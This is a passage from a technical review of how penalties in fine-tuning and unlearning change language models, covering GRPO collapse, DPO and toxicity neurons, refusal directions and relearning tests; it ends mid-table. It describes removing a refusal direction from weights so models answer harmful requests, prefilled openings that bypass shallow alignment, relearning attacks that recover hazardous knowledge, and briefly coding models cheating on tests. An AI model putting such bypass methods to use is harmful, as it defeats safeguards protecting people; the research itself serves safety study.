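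Deng and colleagues then reduced the penalty on such tokens. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks rose from 33.9 per cent under GRPO to 36.3 for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 41.1 to 41.9 for the maths-trained one. Removing every penalty from the maths-trained model's training lowered its average to 39.8. The penalties were therefore useful overall, even though they also suppressed some correct reasoning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO and defines a token-level score for finding harmful tokens before the update.

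### Collapse in search agents

The problem is worse for agents that use a search engine, because a failed run can begin with the right search. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, counted a failed run's first search as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful run's. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of failed runs with a correct first search rose to about 60 per cent by step 140 of training.

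The probability of correct responses first stagnated while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability declined slowly but the reward kept rising, so a trainer watching only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and training collapsed. Near the end, a single update lowered the probability of the correct responses on more than half of the sampled questions, and the model started to write nonsense.

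The decline accelerates because a penalty has a stronger effect on less likely tokens. As the model becomes less confident in searches that appear in both right and wrong runs, each penalty on a wrong run suppresses those searches more. Search results make this worse because the model assigns lower probability to its own next words after text it did not write.

To prevent this, the researchers added a regularisation term that applies when an action in an unpenalised run becomes less likely overall. It acts only on the tokens responsible for the drop. GRPO without the term collapsed within 300 steps in all four models they tested, but training with it stayed stable. A 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.480 on seven question-answering datasets with the term, compared with 0.350 for GRPO's best checkpoint before the collapse. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since limiting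 how far probabilities fall could also stabilise training that was failing for another reason.

### Training on penalties alone

These results might suggest that penalties mostly do harm, but models can also learn a great deal from penalties alone. In the experiment described earlier, Zhu and colleagues almost matched GRPO's single-try accuracy without rewarding any correct answer. The difference between penalties and rewards is clearer when the model has many attempts at each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once:

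| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Rewarding correct answers made the model concentrate on a few solutions, so extra attempts helped less. Penalising wrong answers kept its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, near the starting level. Zhu and colleagues infer that penalties move probability to alternatives the model already considered plausible. Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, support this. Its makers had trained it to reason at length in a "thinking" mode, where it scored 94.5 per cent on MATH. With that mode off, training on penalties alone raised its score to 94.0 per cent, about the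 same as GRPO, while training on rewards alone did not improve it.

Squeezing does less damage here because the model samples its own mistakes, so most of the penalised responses are likely under the model. The updates against a mistake also stop once the model no longer makes it.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared penalties alone, rewards alone, and a GRPO variant that uses both, and found that the results depended on the model. For a maths-trained Qwen model, penalties alone helped, but less than the combination. For a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, either signal alone made reasoning worse as training went on, though penalties preserved performance on held-out problems better than rewards did. For Qwen3-8B-Base, penalties alone brought no steady improvement, and the model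 eventually produced garbled characters because probability kept moving from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. Rewards alone taught the same model to guess answers without reasoning.

Tang and colleagues also varied which tokens in wrong responses were penalised more heavily. Entropy rose when the extra penalty fell on high-probability tokens and dropped when it fell on low-probability ones. Both results match the example with four continuations.

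Solutions with wrong final answers can contain a lot of useful reasoning. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate maths solutions with either right or wrong final answers. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B did equally well on maths, averaging 53.5 per cent. On general reasoning, the version trained on wrong solutions scored 66.2 and the version trained on right ones scored 51.4. The experiment doesn't test penalties, because imitation makes the wrong solutions more likely, but it suggests that a uniform penalty can make a lot of useful text less likely.

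### Endpoint probing

A single update may send probability to particular alternatives, but later updates can send it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues developed endpoint probing to check whether penalties keep steering a model the same way throughout training. They let training finish, collect the final model's responses to held-out prompts, and treat these responses as the endpoint. They then go back to earlier checkpoints and calculate whether the next update would have made those responses more likely:

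score = ∇L_end · ∇L

L_end is the loss on the final responses, and L is the training loss. A positive score means the update moves the model towards its endpoint. Gradients add together, so the researchers can score the rewards and the penalties separately. Suppose ∇L_end is (2, 1), the rewards contribute a gradient of (1.5, 0) and the penalties contribute (−1, 1). Taking the dot product of each with ∇L_end gives a score of 3 for the rewards and −1 for the penalties, so the whole update scores 2. The formula is an approximation for small steps, but it closely matched the measured effects of single updates.

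Under negative preference optimization, an unlearning method that uses only penalties, the score stayed positive throughout training. The probability kept moving in a consistent direction, probably because the training set doesn't change, nothing opposes the penalties, and the model's own tendencies determine where the probability goes.

DPO also raises the probability of the chosen answers, and this mostly determined the direction in which the model moved. On new prompts from the training distribution, the penalties showed no clear steering effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the penalties at first pushed the model away from its final responses while the rewards pushed it towards them, and later the penalties pushed towards them and the rewards away. This may be because the fixed chosen answers provide little guidance on unfamiliar prompts, so the final responses there depend more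 on which responses the penalties have suppressed.

When Wang and colleagues removed the penalties early in DPO training, or the rewards late in it, the model won fewer comparisons. The component with the negative score had apparently been restraining the other, so a negative score doesn't mean that the penalties were doing harm.

In PPO and GRPO, the rewards always pushed the model towards its final responses, while the penalties mostly pushed it away from them. The two effects nearly cancelled. These methods keep sampling new responses, so the responses being penalised change as the model does. An answer that gains probability when a mistake disappears may be penalised in the next batch. Wang and colleagues conclude that penalties here help the model keep exploring. The score doesn't show whether that exploration found anything better, because the endpoint is only where training stopped.

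### Where in a response the change occurs

Probability can also shift unevenly within a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The models differed mainly over the first few tokens. Base models became much less likely to comply once their answer began with a refusal phrase. Chat models often complied if an attacker supplied the first words of a harmful answer. Training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal made the models more resistant.

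The logit calculation suggests how penalties contribute to shallow alignment, although safety training also uses imitation, so the problem is not specific to penalties. Suppose a harmful answer starts with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.50, and each later token has a probability of 0.95 given the text before it. A penalty of size 1 lowers the logit of "Sure" by 0.50 and that of each later token by only 0.05. Once "Sure" is rare, the model seldom writes the rest of the answer, so the later tokens are seldom penalised. The whole answer can become a hundred times less likely while its later tokens remain almost as likely as before if someone supplies the opening.

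In long reasoning, the important changes may come much later. In *ACPO*, Xie, You and colleagues (2026) paired right and wrong solutions to the same competition problems and marked the first substantive error in each wrong one. The model was about equally uncertain in both solutions before that point, but more uncertain in the wrong one afterwards. Many uncertain tokens in a failed response therefore result from the mistake, yet a uniform penalty applies as strongly to them as to the step that caused it. ACPO penalises tokens more heavily where the model was confident, and it outperformed uniform credit in maths and coding tests.

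He, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the opposite in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*. They show that the information a token carries about the outcome cannot, on average, exceed the token's entropy. The choice between the four continuations has an entropy of about 1.4 bits, more than enough to determine whether the response passes or fails. A token the model chooses with a probability of 0.99 over a single alternative has only about 0.08 bits. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one group of tokens at a time, penalising only high-entropy tokens worked about 1.5 times faster than penalising only low-entropy ones and led to higher accuracy.

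The two findings are compatible if uncertainty matters where the model makes a mistake but not in the confused text that follows. High-entropy tokens occur in both places, and entropy alone can't be used to tell them apart. As with S-trace, choosing tokens by their uncertainty can miss a mistake the model makes confidently.

### What output probabilities cannot show

Most of these studies measure the probability of specific texts, but a behaviour can appear in many texts. In Razin and colleagues' harmless cases, the model moved from one spelling of "Yes" to another. A coding model could likewise switch from one version of the 366 branch to another. To find out whether cheating has declined, researchers need to sample new solutions and test the code.

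Even complete output probabilities would not show which part of the network had changed. Suppose the logit for special-casing is the product of an activation of 2, which represents the trick, and a link to the output with weight 1. Training can halve the logit by halving the activation, which weakens the computation, or by halving the link, which weakens only its route to the output. Every probability for that text would be the same in both cases. The theory behind likelihood displacement can't distinguish them either, because it treats the hidden embedding as directly trainable and leaves out the layers that compute it. Endpoint probing uses the gradients of the weights, but combines them into a single number.

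## What changes inside the network

Researchers compare a network's weights and activations before and after training to find out whether a penalty weakened a computation or only its influence on the output. The most detailed comparisons suggest that fine-tuning leaves much of the original computation in place and changes how strongly the network uses it. But most of these comparisons examine a whole training procedure, of which the penalty is only one part.

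### Tools for comparing two networks

For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. The neurons in a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) respond to patterns at the current token. If x is the residual stream, the MLP adds

Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = act(k_i · x)

Neuron i has a key k_i, which determines the patterns that activate it, and a value v_i, which it writes to the stream. The function act leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or zero. Training can therefore reduce a neuron's effect by changing its key or value, or it can leave both unchanged and alter earlier layers so that x no longer matches the key.

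Ablation shows whether a behaviour depends on the component removed. If nothing changes, another component may have taken over the work.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation from another run, which can use a different prompt or a different model. A researcher could copy some neurons' activations from the penalised coding model into the original. If this reduced cheating by half as much as the penalty did, the changes in those activations would be enough to produce half of the penalty's effect. Patching doesn't identify which weights are responsible, because a neuron's activation depends on every layer before it.

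Attribution methods score the connections between components, known as edges. The direct way is to cut one edge at a time and record the change in the loss, but this takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the changes from one forward and one backward pass:

change in loss ≈ −∇_H L · O

Here O is what the earlier component contributes, H is the input of the later one, and L is the loss. The formula approximates the loss as linear in H, which can be badly wrong when the model is confident. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−h)), where h is 4 and comes entirely from one edge. The formula predicts that cutting the edge will raise the loss by 0.07, but the actual increase is 0.68.

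Similarity measures are simpler. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers can also compare attention patterns, or pass a middle layer's activations straight to the output layer to see which token becomes most likely. These methods show how much has changed, but not whether the change matters.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning are also the most causally important. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters to imitate correct answers in sentiment classification, translation and question answering. The layers that changed most were usually not the ones with the highest attribution scores. A large change in a layer after a penalty is therefore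 weak evidence that the layer causes the penalty's effect.

The same experiments also showed damage like that expected from collateral suppression. The more high-scoring components two dissimilar tasks shared, the more training on one reduced performance on the other. Freezing the shared components recovered part of the lost performance. This training didn't penalise any responses, so such damage doesn't require a penalty.

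### Toxicity under DPO

The most closely studied case is a model that learns to write fewer insults and swear words. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched for neurons whose values pointed in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one such neuron's value from the last layer cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

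They then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while steered towards toxicity. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

DPO barely changed the weights. Every weight matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic neurons' keys and values were almost the same as before. But the toxic neurons were less active because small changes in many earlier layers had added up to an offset in the residual stream, which now matched the toxic keys less well. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

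For example, a neuron with GPT-2's activation function has an activation of 0.84 when k · x is 1. If the offset lowers k · x to 0.1, the activation falls to 0.05, although the key and the value are unchanged. Multiplying the key by 10 restores the activation to 0.84. Lee and colleagues did this to seven toxic neurons, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its value before fine-tuning.

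This shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that suppressing them made the model less toxic, because a tenfold boost does more than undo the offset. It amplifies any remaining activation, and it would push a neuron that the offset had moved below zero even lower.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons. They ran DPO on GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They then took each original model and set the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO. If DPO does work mainly this way, the change should have reproduced most of its effect, but it reproduced 24 per cent in GPT-2, 17 in Mistral, 3 in Llama and 2.5 in Gemma.

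The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. After training, slightly more than half of all neurons wrote less in the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups, depending on whether the neuron's value pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. A negative activation reverses what a neuron writes, so a neuron with an anti-toxic value and a slightly negative activation adds a little toxicity. Raising the activation removes that toxicity.

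They patched the groups one after another, keeping the earlier ones in place. The table converts the resulting toxicity scores into shares of DPO's total reduction:

| Group, in the order patched | Change under DPO | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic value, positive activation | Activation falls | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Anti-toxic value, negative activation | Activation rises | 57% | 9% | 55% | 62% |
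| Toxic value, negative activation | Activation falls further | 7% | 29% | 12% | 22% |
| Anti-toxic value, positive activation | Activation rises | 16% | 44% | 19% | 32% |
| All four | | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The totals can exceed 100 per cent because patching leaves out the neurons that counteracted the effect. Each group's share also depends on the order of patching, since a group patched last acts on a network that the others have already changed. Adding up such numbers can therefore be misleading. In Mistral, patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 17 per cent of the effect, but patching the whole first group, about 70,000 neurons, reproduced only 2 per cent.

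As a further check, Yang and colleagues edited activations directly instead of training the model. In Llama, shifting the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, in the direction that should reduce toxicity, brought the toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO. The edited model was worse than the DPO model at reproducing the wording of Wikipedia sentences, so the edit didn't exactly reproduce the effects of training.

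Yang and colleagues later showed that a handful of toxic neurons can't explain most of DPO's effect, even in the model for which Lee and colleagues proposed the idea. Their study does not show that DPO removed the harmful capabilities, which they describe as thinly masked. They also found that the neurons' values had hardly changed.

If small weight changes can halve a model's toxicity, a cosine similarity of 0.99 between weights before and after fine-tuning can't show that a computation is intact. Fine-tuning barely changed the toxic neurons' weights, but it also barely changed nearly all the others, including those that must have produced the new behaviour. Small changes can add up, since a thousand neurons that each move the residual stream by 0.01 in the same direction move it by 10 in total.

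Both studies also averaged activations over 20 tokens that the models generated, so part of the drop may only reflect politer text. Lee and colleagues do have some evidence from identical text, using 295 prompts that GPT-2 would have continued with a particular swear word. The middle layers promoted that word far less after DPO, so the suppression begins well before the output. In the terms used earlier for the date function, the signal itself is weaker, rather than strong but blocked by a gate at the last step. The neurons that could carry the signal remain.

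### A single direction for refusal

Refusal gives clearer evidence of a gate. During fine-tuning, chat models learn to decline harmful requests that their base models would often have answered. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 such models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at different layers and token positions, then tested the resulting directions to find the most effective one.

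They then removed that direction from the residual stream at every layer and every token:

x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. If x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). With the direction gone, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. Asked for the benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

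The same removal can be written into the weights by subtracting the direction from every matrix that adds to the residual stream. On a standard set of harmful requests, this raised the success rate from 7 to 79 per cent for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, the rate rose from zero to only 23 per cent with the default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but reached 80 per cent without it.

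Removing one learned signal was enough to make these models write harmful answers, without teaching them how. The ability had therefore survived safety training but was blocked, as expected if the training had added a gate. But Arditi and colleagues found this both in models aligned through preference training and in models aligned by imitating good responses, so a gate can form without any penalty.

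Later work has corrected the claim that only one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found many directions that can control it, together forming a multi-dimensional cone. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including declining to help with crimes, asking for missing information and explaining that a model has no body. Their directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

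Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. But when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, while the models still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete, unsupported or addressed to a human. Removing a direction built from all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. The original experiment had found an effective control for refusing harmful requests, but this may not be the only mechanism behind refusal.

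Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in models that reason before answering, both the activations and the written reasoning carried the refusal. Steering the activations worked less well when the chain of thought was held fixed. To measure the reasoning's influence separately, the experimenters also gave the unsteered model a compliant chain of thought from a steered run. Removing a direction might therefore fail to restore a behaviour the model is still capable of, because the written reasoning still blocks it.

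### Reinforcement learning and the base model's circuits

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. If reinforcement learning mostly reuses existing circuits, it should disturb them less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on science questions, using a model with 3 billion parameters. They searched for each model's circuit separately by swapping attention heads' activations between two versions of a question and finding the heads for which the swap changed the answer accordingly.

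The base model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of all the heads in the network. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68 per cent of them, and the supervised model kept 52 per cent. Circuits this large overlap by chance. A random set of heads the size of the reinforcement-learning circuit would include about 51 per cent of the base circuit, and one the size of the supervised circuit would include about 46 per cent. On this measure, the supervised model's circuit resembled the original only slightly more than a random selection would.

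The reinforcement-learning run also started from the supervised model, so either training brought some of the original heads back into use or the search returns somewhat different heads each time. Repeating the search on a single model would show how much of the gap is noise. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning model forgot less of its earlier abilities than the supervised model, even though its output probabilities had drifted further from the base model's and the usual KL penalty would therefore have been larger for it.

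Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity*, measured the strength of connections instead. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, one from before the last stage of training and one from after it, on mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved. Their "activation intensity" is the average size of the edge attribution scores.

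It generally rose after PPO and GRPO but showed no consistent trend after DPO. On college mathematics, measured over an excerpt half as long as the average answer, it rose by 16 per cent in the PPO model and 2 per cent in one of the GRPO models, and fell by 5 per cent in the DPO model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fresh responses that PPO and GRPO sample during training.

Only one pair used DPO, so the difference could also come from that model or its data. The measure's name is also slightly misleading, because an edge's score multiplies what the edge carries by how sensitive the loss is to it, and so can rise without any activation getting stronger. Zhang and colleagues also computed the scores on each model's own text rather than on shared text. PPO and GRPO combine rewards with penalties, so a general increase in intensity is weak evidence about what happens to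 the computation behind a penalised response.

### One circuit behind several biases

A more detailed study, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), follows a single circuit through successive stages of training. It examines why models abandon right answers in multiple-choice tests when the prompt contains a cue that points to a wrong option. Cues included a user's remark that the answer is probably B, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example in which the same question had the wrong label.

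The researchers reset a few attention heads to the outputs they had on the same question without the cue. In three of five models, resetting eight heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches to the wrong answer, across all four kinds of cue. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent. Most of the base models already followed cues in plain text. When the researchers copied the base model's weights for these heads into the aligned model, its behaviour barely changed, so training had not built cue-following into those weights.

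Base models seldom answer correctly in the chat format, so there are few right answers for a cue to change. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, made it follow cues as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Comparing models only in the chat format would have suggested that alignment had created the bias. In plain text, alignment significantly reduced cue-following in four of six models and increased it in one.

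The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 tests. To see how, Gupta and colleagues copied the attention patterns in six middle layers from the model after this stage into the model before it, and vice versa. Each swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other model's level. In one of the two training pipelines, the first control swaps failed a rule the researchers had set in advance, apparently because some included a layer in the circuit. New controls that avoided that layer moved the effect by less than 30 per cent.

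This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change when and how strongly a model uses an existing circuit, at least in multiple-choice tests on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But the behaviour grew stronger here, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty on it. The study does suggest that a penalty on the circuit might also remove useful behaviour. Reducing a 2-billion-parameter model's attention to the cue to a tenth removed 75 per cent of the wrong answers the cue had added, but also 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy from correct cues.

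### A behaviour that returned by another route

When a behaviour comes back after further training, the training has not necessarily reversed whatever suppressed it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested for such a reversal in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They removed or weakened the refusal direction in the weights, much as Arditi and colleagues had done, so they knew exactly which change had suppressed refusal. This lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent.

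They then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instruction data, of which roughly 0.1 per cent consisted of refusals. Refusal rose to 61 per cent, which means that the edit lost 69 per cent of its effect on average. To check whether training had put the missing direction back, they measured how strongly the weights could write in that direction:

recovery = (after fine-tuning − after the edit) / (before the edit − after the edit)

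A full reversal would give 1. The average was 0.01 after this training and 0.004 across all the experiments, which included a similar edit that made answers shorter. The updates affected the edited direction more than a random one, but in a pattern almost unrelated to what the edit had removed.

The models must have learned another way to refuse. Glass and colleagues did not trace it, and they did not remove the direction a second time to see whether refusal still depended on it. The new method may have been easy to learn because the edit left most of the network unchanged, probably including whatever detects harmful requests. The result also complicates relearning tests, including those that check whether unlearned knowledge survives. Fast relearning suggests that something useful remained in the network, but the model may not have returned to its old computation.

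The researchers also trained the edited models with RLHF, using PPO and a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. This was the part of the experiment closest to a penalty on compliance. The refusal rate stayed at 7 per cent, and the edit lost only 2 per cent of its effect. One likely reason is that the edited models rarely refused, so PPO had few refusals to reinforce, whereas the instruction data included refusals. The two runs used different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't show that penalties are generally weaker than examples.

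### Separating the penalty from the rest of training

The evidence that training gates an ability rather than removing it is strongest for refusal, where taking away one signal brings back answers that training had suppressed. The evidence is more moderate for toxicity. The neurons survive and can still produce insults, but the model uses them less, and the change is spread so widely that no single component acts as the gate. Neither result rules out some weakening, because a weakened ability could still be enough to write an insult or answer a harmful question.

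The length of training may also matter. Penalties have less effect as a behaviour becomes rare, so little pressure remains to remove the computation behind it. The toxicity training in GPT-2 stopped after about 6,000 pairs. Longer training, or later training on unrelated tasks, could gradually weaken weights that the first penalties left unchanged.

None of these experiments isolates the penalty. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in the same update that penalizes the rejected one, so the shift towards polite text in the toxicity experiments could have come from either. GPT-2 had less to learn from the preferred continuations because they were already its own most likely ones, but that doesn't apply to the other three models. The refusal direction appears in models that learned by imitation, and imitation also brought refusal back in the edited models.

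A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one model on the same responses, one with penalties only, one with rewards only and one with both, much as Zhu and colleagues did for mathematics. Researchers would stop each run when the unwanted behaviour had fallen by the same amount, since a larger change in output would probably bring a larger change inside. They could then patch activations between the copies on identical text. If only the penalised copies lost the internal signal for the behaviour, the penalty would be the likely cause. If the copy trained only on rewards lost it too, making other responses more likely would have been enough to remove the signal.

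## Whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered

Unlearning isolates the effect of penalties better than most training does, because its simplest method only lowers the probability of chosen texts and rewards nothing in their place. Researchers can then retrain the model briefly and measure how much of the knowledge returns. It usually returns quickly. Cases where it hasn't are harder to interpret, partly because a badly damaged model also fails to recover.

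### Three unlearning methods

Unlearning starts from a forget set, which contains the knowledge the trainers want to remove, and usually also a retain set of texts on which the model should behave as before. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set. For each text x, the weights change by

Δθ = −η ∇log π(x)

Gradient ascent on the forget set is the policy-gradient update with an advantage of −1, except that the trainers supply the text. The penalty pushes harder on a token's logit as the token becomes less likely, and the loss has no minimum at which training could settle. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) warns that gradient ascent can destroy knowledge far beyond the forget set. Trainers therefore often also train normally on the retain set, but this doesn't always prevent the damage.

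Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the rejected half of DPO and drops the chosen half. If r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is −(2/β) log σ(−β log r), and differentiating it gives

Δθ = −η w ∇log π(x), where w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1, so w is 1 and the update is the same as gradient ascent. With β at 0.1, w falls to 0.18 once the text has become ten billion times less likely, and to 0.02 after another factor of ten billion. In a passage of 100 tokens, the first drop corresponds to each token losing only about a fifth of its probability. NPO therefore limits the damage it does to the model, but its updates also shrink while each token is still fairly likely.

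Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) doesn't use output probabilities to make the model forget. It picks a random direction u and trains the model so that its activations h(t) at a chosen layer approach the same point, c·u, for every token of the forget set:

loss = Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. Suppose the target c·u is (6, 0), and sentences about two battles produce activations of (3, 4) and (1, 5). Training pushes both activations towards (6, 0), so later layers lose the differences they need to answer questions about either battle.

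### Building a relearning test

If researchers retrain a model on the forget set and then ask about the same facts, a good score is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the model could have just learned the facts again. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use a stricter design by Deeb and Roger. They split the forget set into parts of 80 and 20 per cent, so that the facts in one part reveal as little as possible about the facts in the other. After unlearning both parts, they retrain the model on the larger one and test it on the smaller one. If the model recalls the facts in the smaller part, it can't have learned them from the retraining.

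Deeb and Roger used this design in 2024 and found that retraining could recover more than 88 per cent of the supposedly removed knowledge. A year earlier, Jain and colleagues had described fine-tuning as learning a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites many safeguards that were undone within a few hundred steps of further training.

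When the test facts overlap with the retraining data, researchers need to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. Suppose retraining raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 25 to 55 per cent. If a model trained from scratch without the forget set makes the same gain, the test has found no remaining knowledge. If that model reaches only 30 per cent, most of the unlearned model's gain came from something already in its weights.

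*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrains several unlearned versions of Llama 2 on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies. The versions unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the biographies rapidly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but its model still picked up the biographies faster than one that had been retrained without them. Good forgetting scores don't predict resistance to relearning. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that a judge model scored at 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting selectively, the best of eight methods on TOFU's smallest forget set. Its forgetting still weakened when researchers retrained the model on the forget set.

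Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model can still recover an ability after learning to match the outputs of a model that never had it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two almost agreed. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model regained it much faster than the oracle learned it. A randomly initialised network that had also learned to copy the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the abilities to forget.

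All three networks produced nearly the same probabilities, so the difference in speed must have come from the weights. This is direct evidence that a network can keep much of what an ability requires even when its outputs match those of a network that never had the ability. A penalty could therefore produce exactly the right outputs and still leave the ability recoverable.

### A secret that returned within three steps

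In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a much smaller transformer, with about 800,000 parameters, until its probability of completing a sentence containing a secret number was 1. NPO reduced that probability to about one in two trillion, but a probe trained to tell memorised text from similar unmemorised text still classified the activations perfectly. It also did so after RMU and three other methods.

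In a separate test, Rupa and Andy suppressed the secret by editing selected parts of the network and then trained on the secret itself. Its probability rose above 0.9 again after one to three steps, depending on which part they had edited. But using the same procedure, they counted two steps for the unedited model, which already knew the secret, so the differences between edits mean little. They also give no count for a network that had never seen the secret, and any network of this size might learn one short sentence easily.

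The perfect probe score also needs caution, because each of these networks held only one secret, which made the probe's task easy. A version with nine secrets was a better test because the probe had to classify secrets it had not seen in training. The probe still scored perfectly after an edit to the weights that store associations had cut recall from 0.98 to less than 0.0001. But it detects a general sign of memorisation, not the content of the secret. In Pythia-70M, a small pretrained language model, removing the direction the probe used barely reduced the model's ability to reproduce its memorised texts. A network can therefore contain a sign that it has memorised a text without using that sign to reproduce it.

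When Rupa and Andy retrained the edited network for 50 steps on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.003. In an untrained network given the same text, it stayed below 0.016. The suppression of this secret survived unrelated training, but other researchers have recovered unlearned knowledge from larger models with harmless data.

### Forgetting and damage

A model that has lost the ability to answer any question will also fail questions about the forget set. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to separate this from selective forgetting by measuring how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight. For a given set of texts, a weight's sensitivity is the average of its squared gradient:

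F_i = mean over texts of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

They compute the weights' sensitivities before and after unlearning, treat each set as a vector, and express the length of the change as a percentage of the original length. If two weights have sensitivities of 3 and 4 before unlearning, and 3 and 3 afterwards, the original vector has length 5 and the change has length 1, so the change is 20 per cent. They do this for the forget set, for related knowledge the model should keep, and for general text.

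The table shows four unlearning methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B. The forget set comes from WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. The last column shows the accuracy recovered after a fixed amount of retraining.

| Method | Change on forget set | Change on related text | Change on general text | Share of accuracy lost on forget set | Accuracy regained |
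|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.2% | None | Under 1 point |
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 48% | 27 points |
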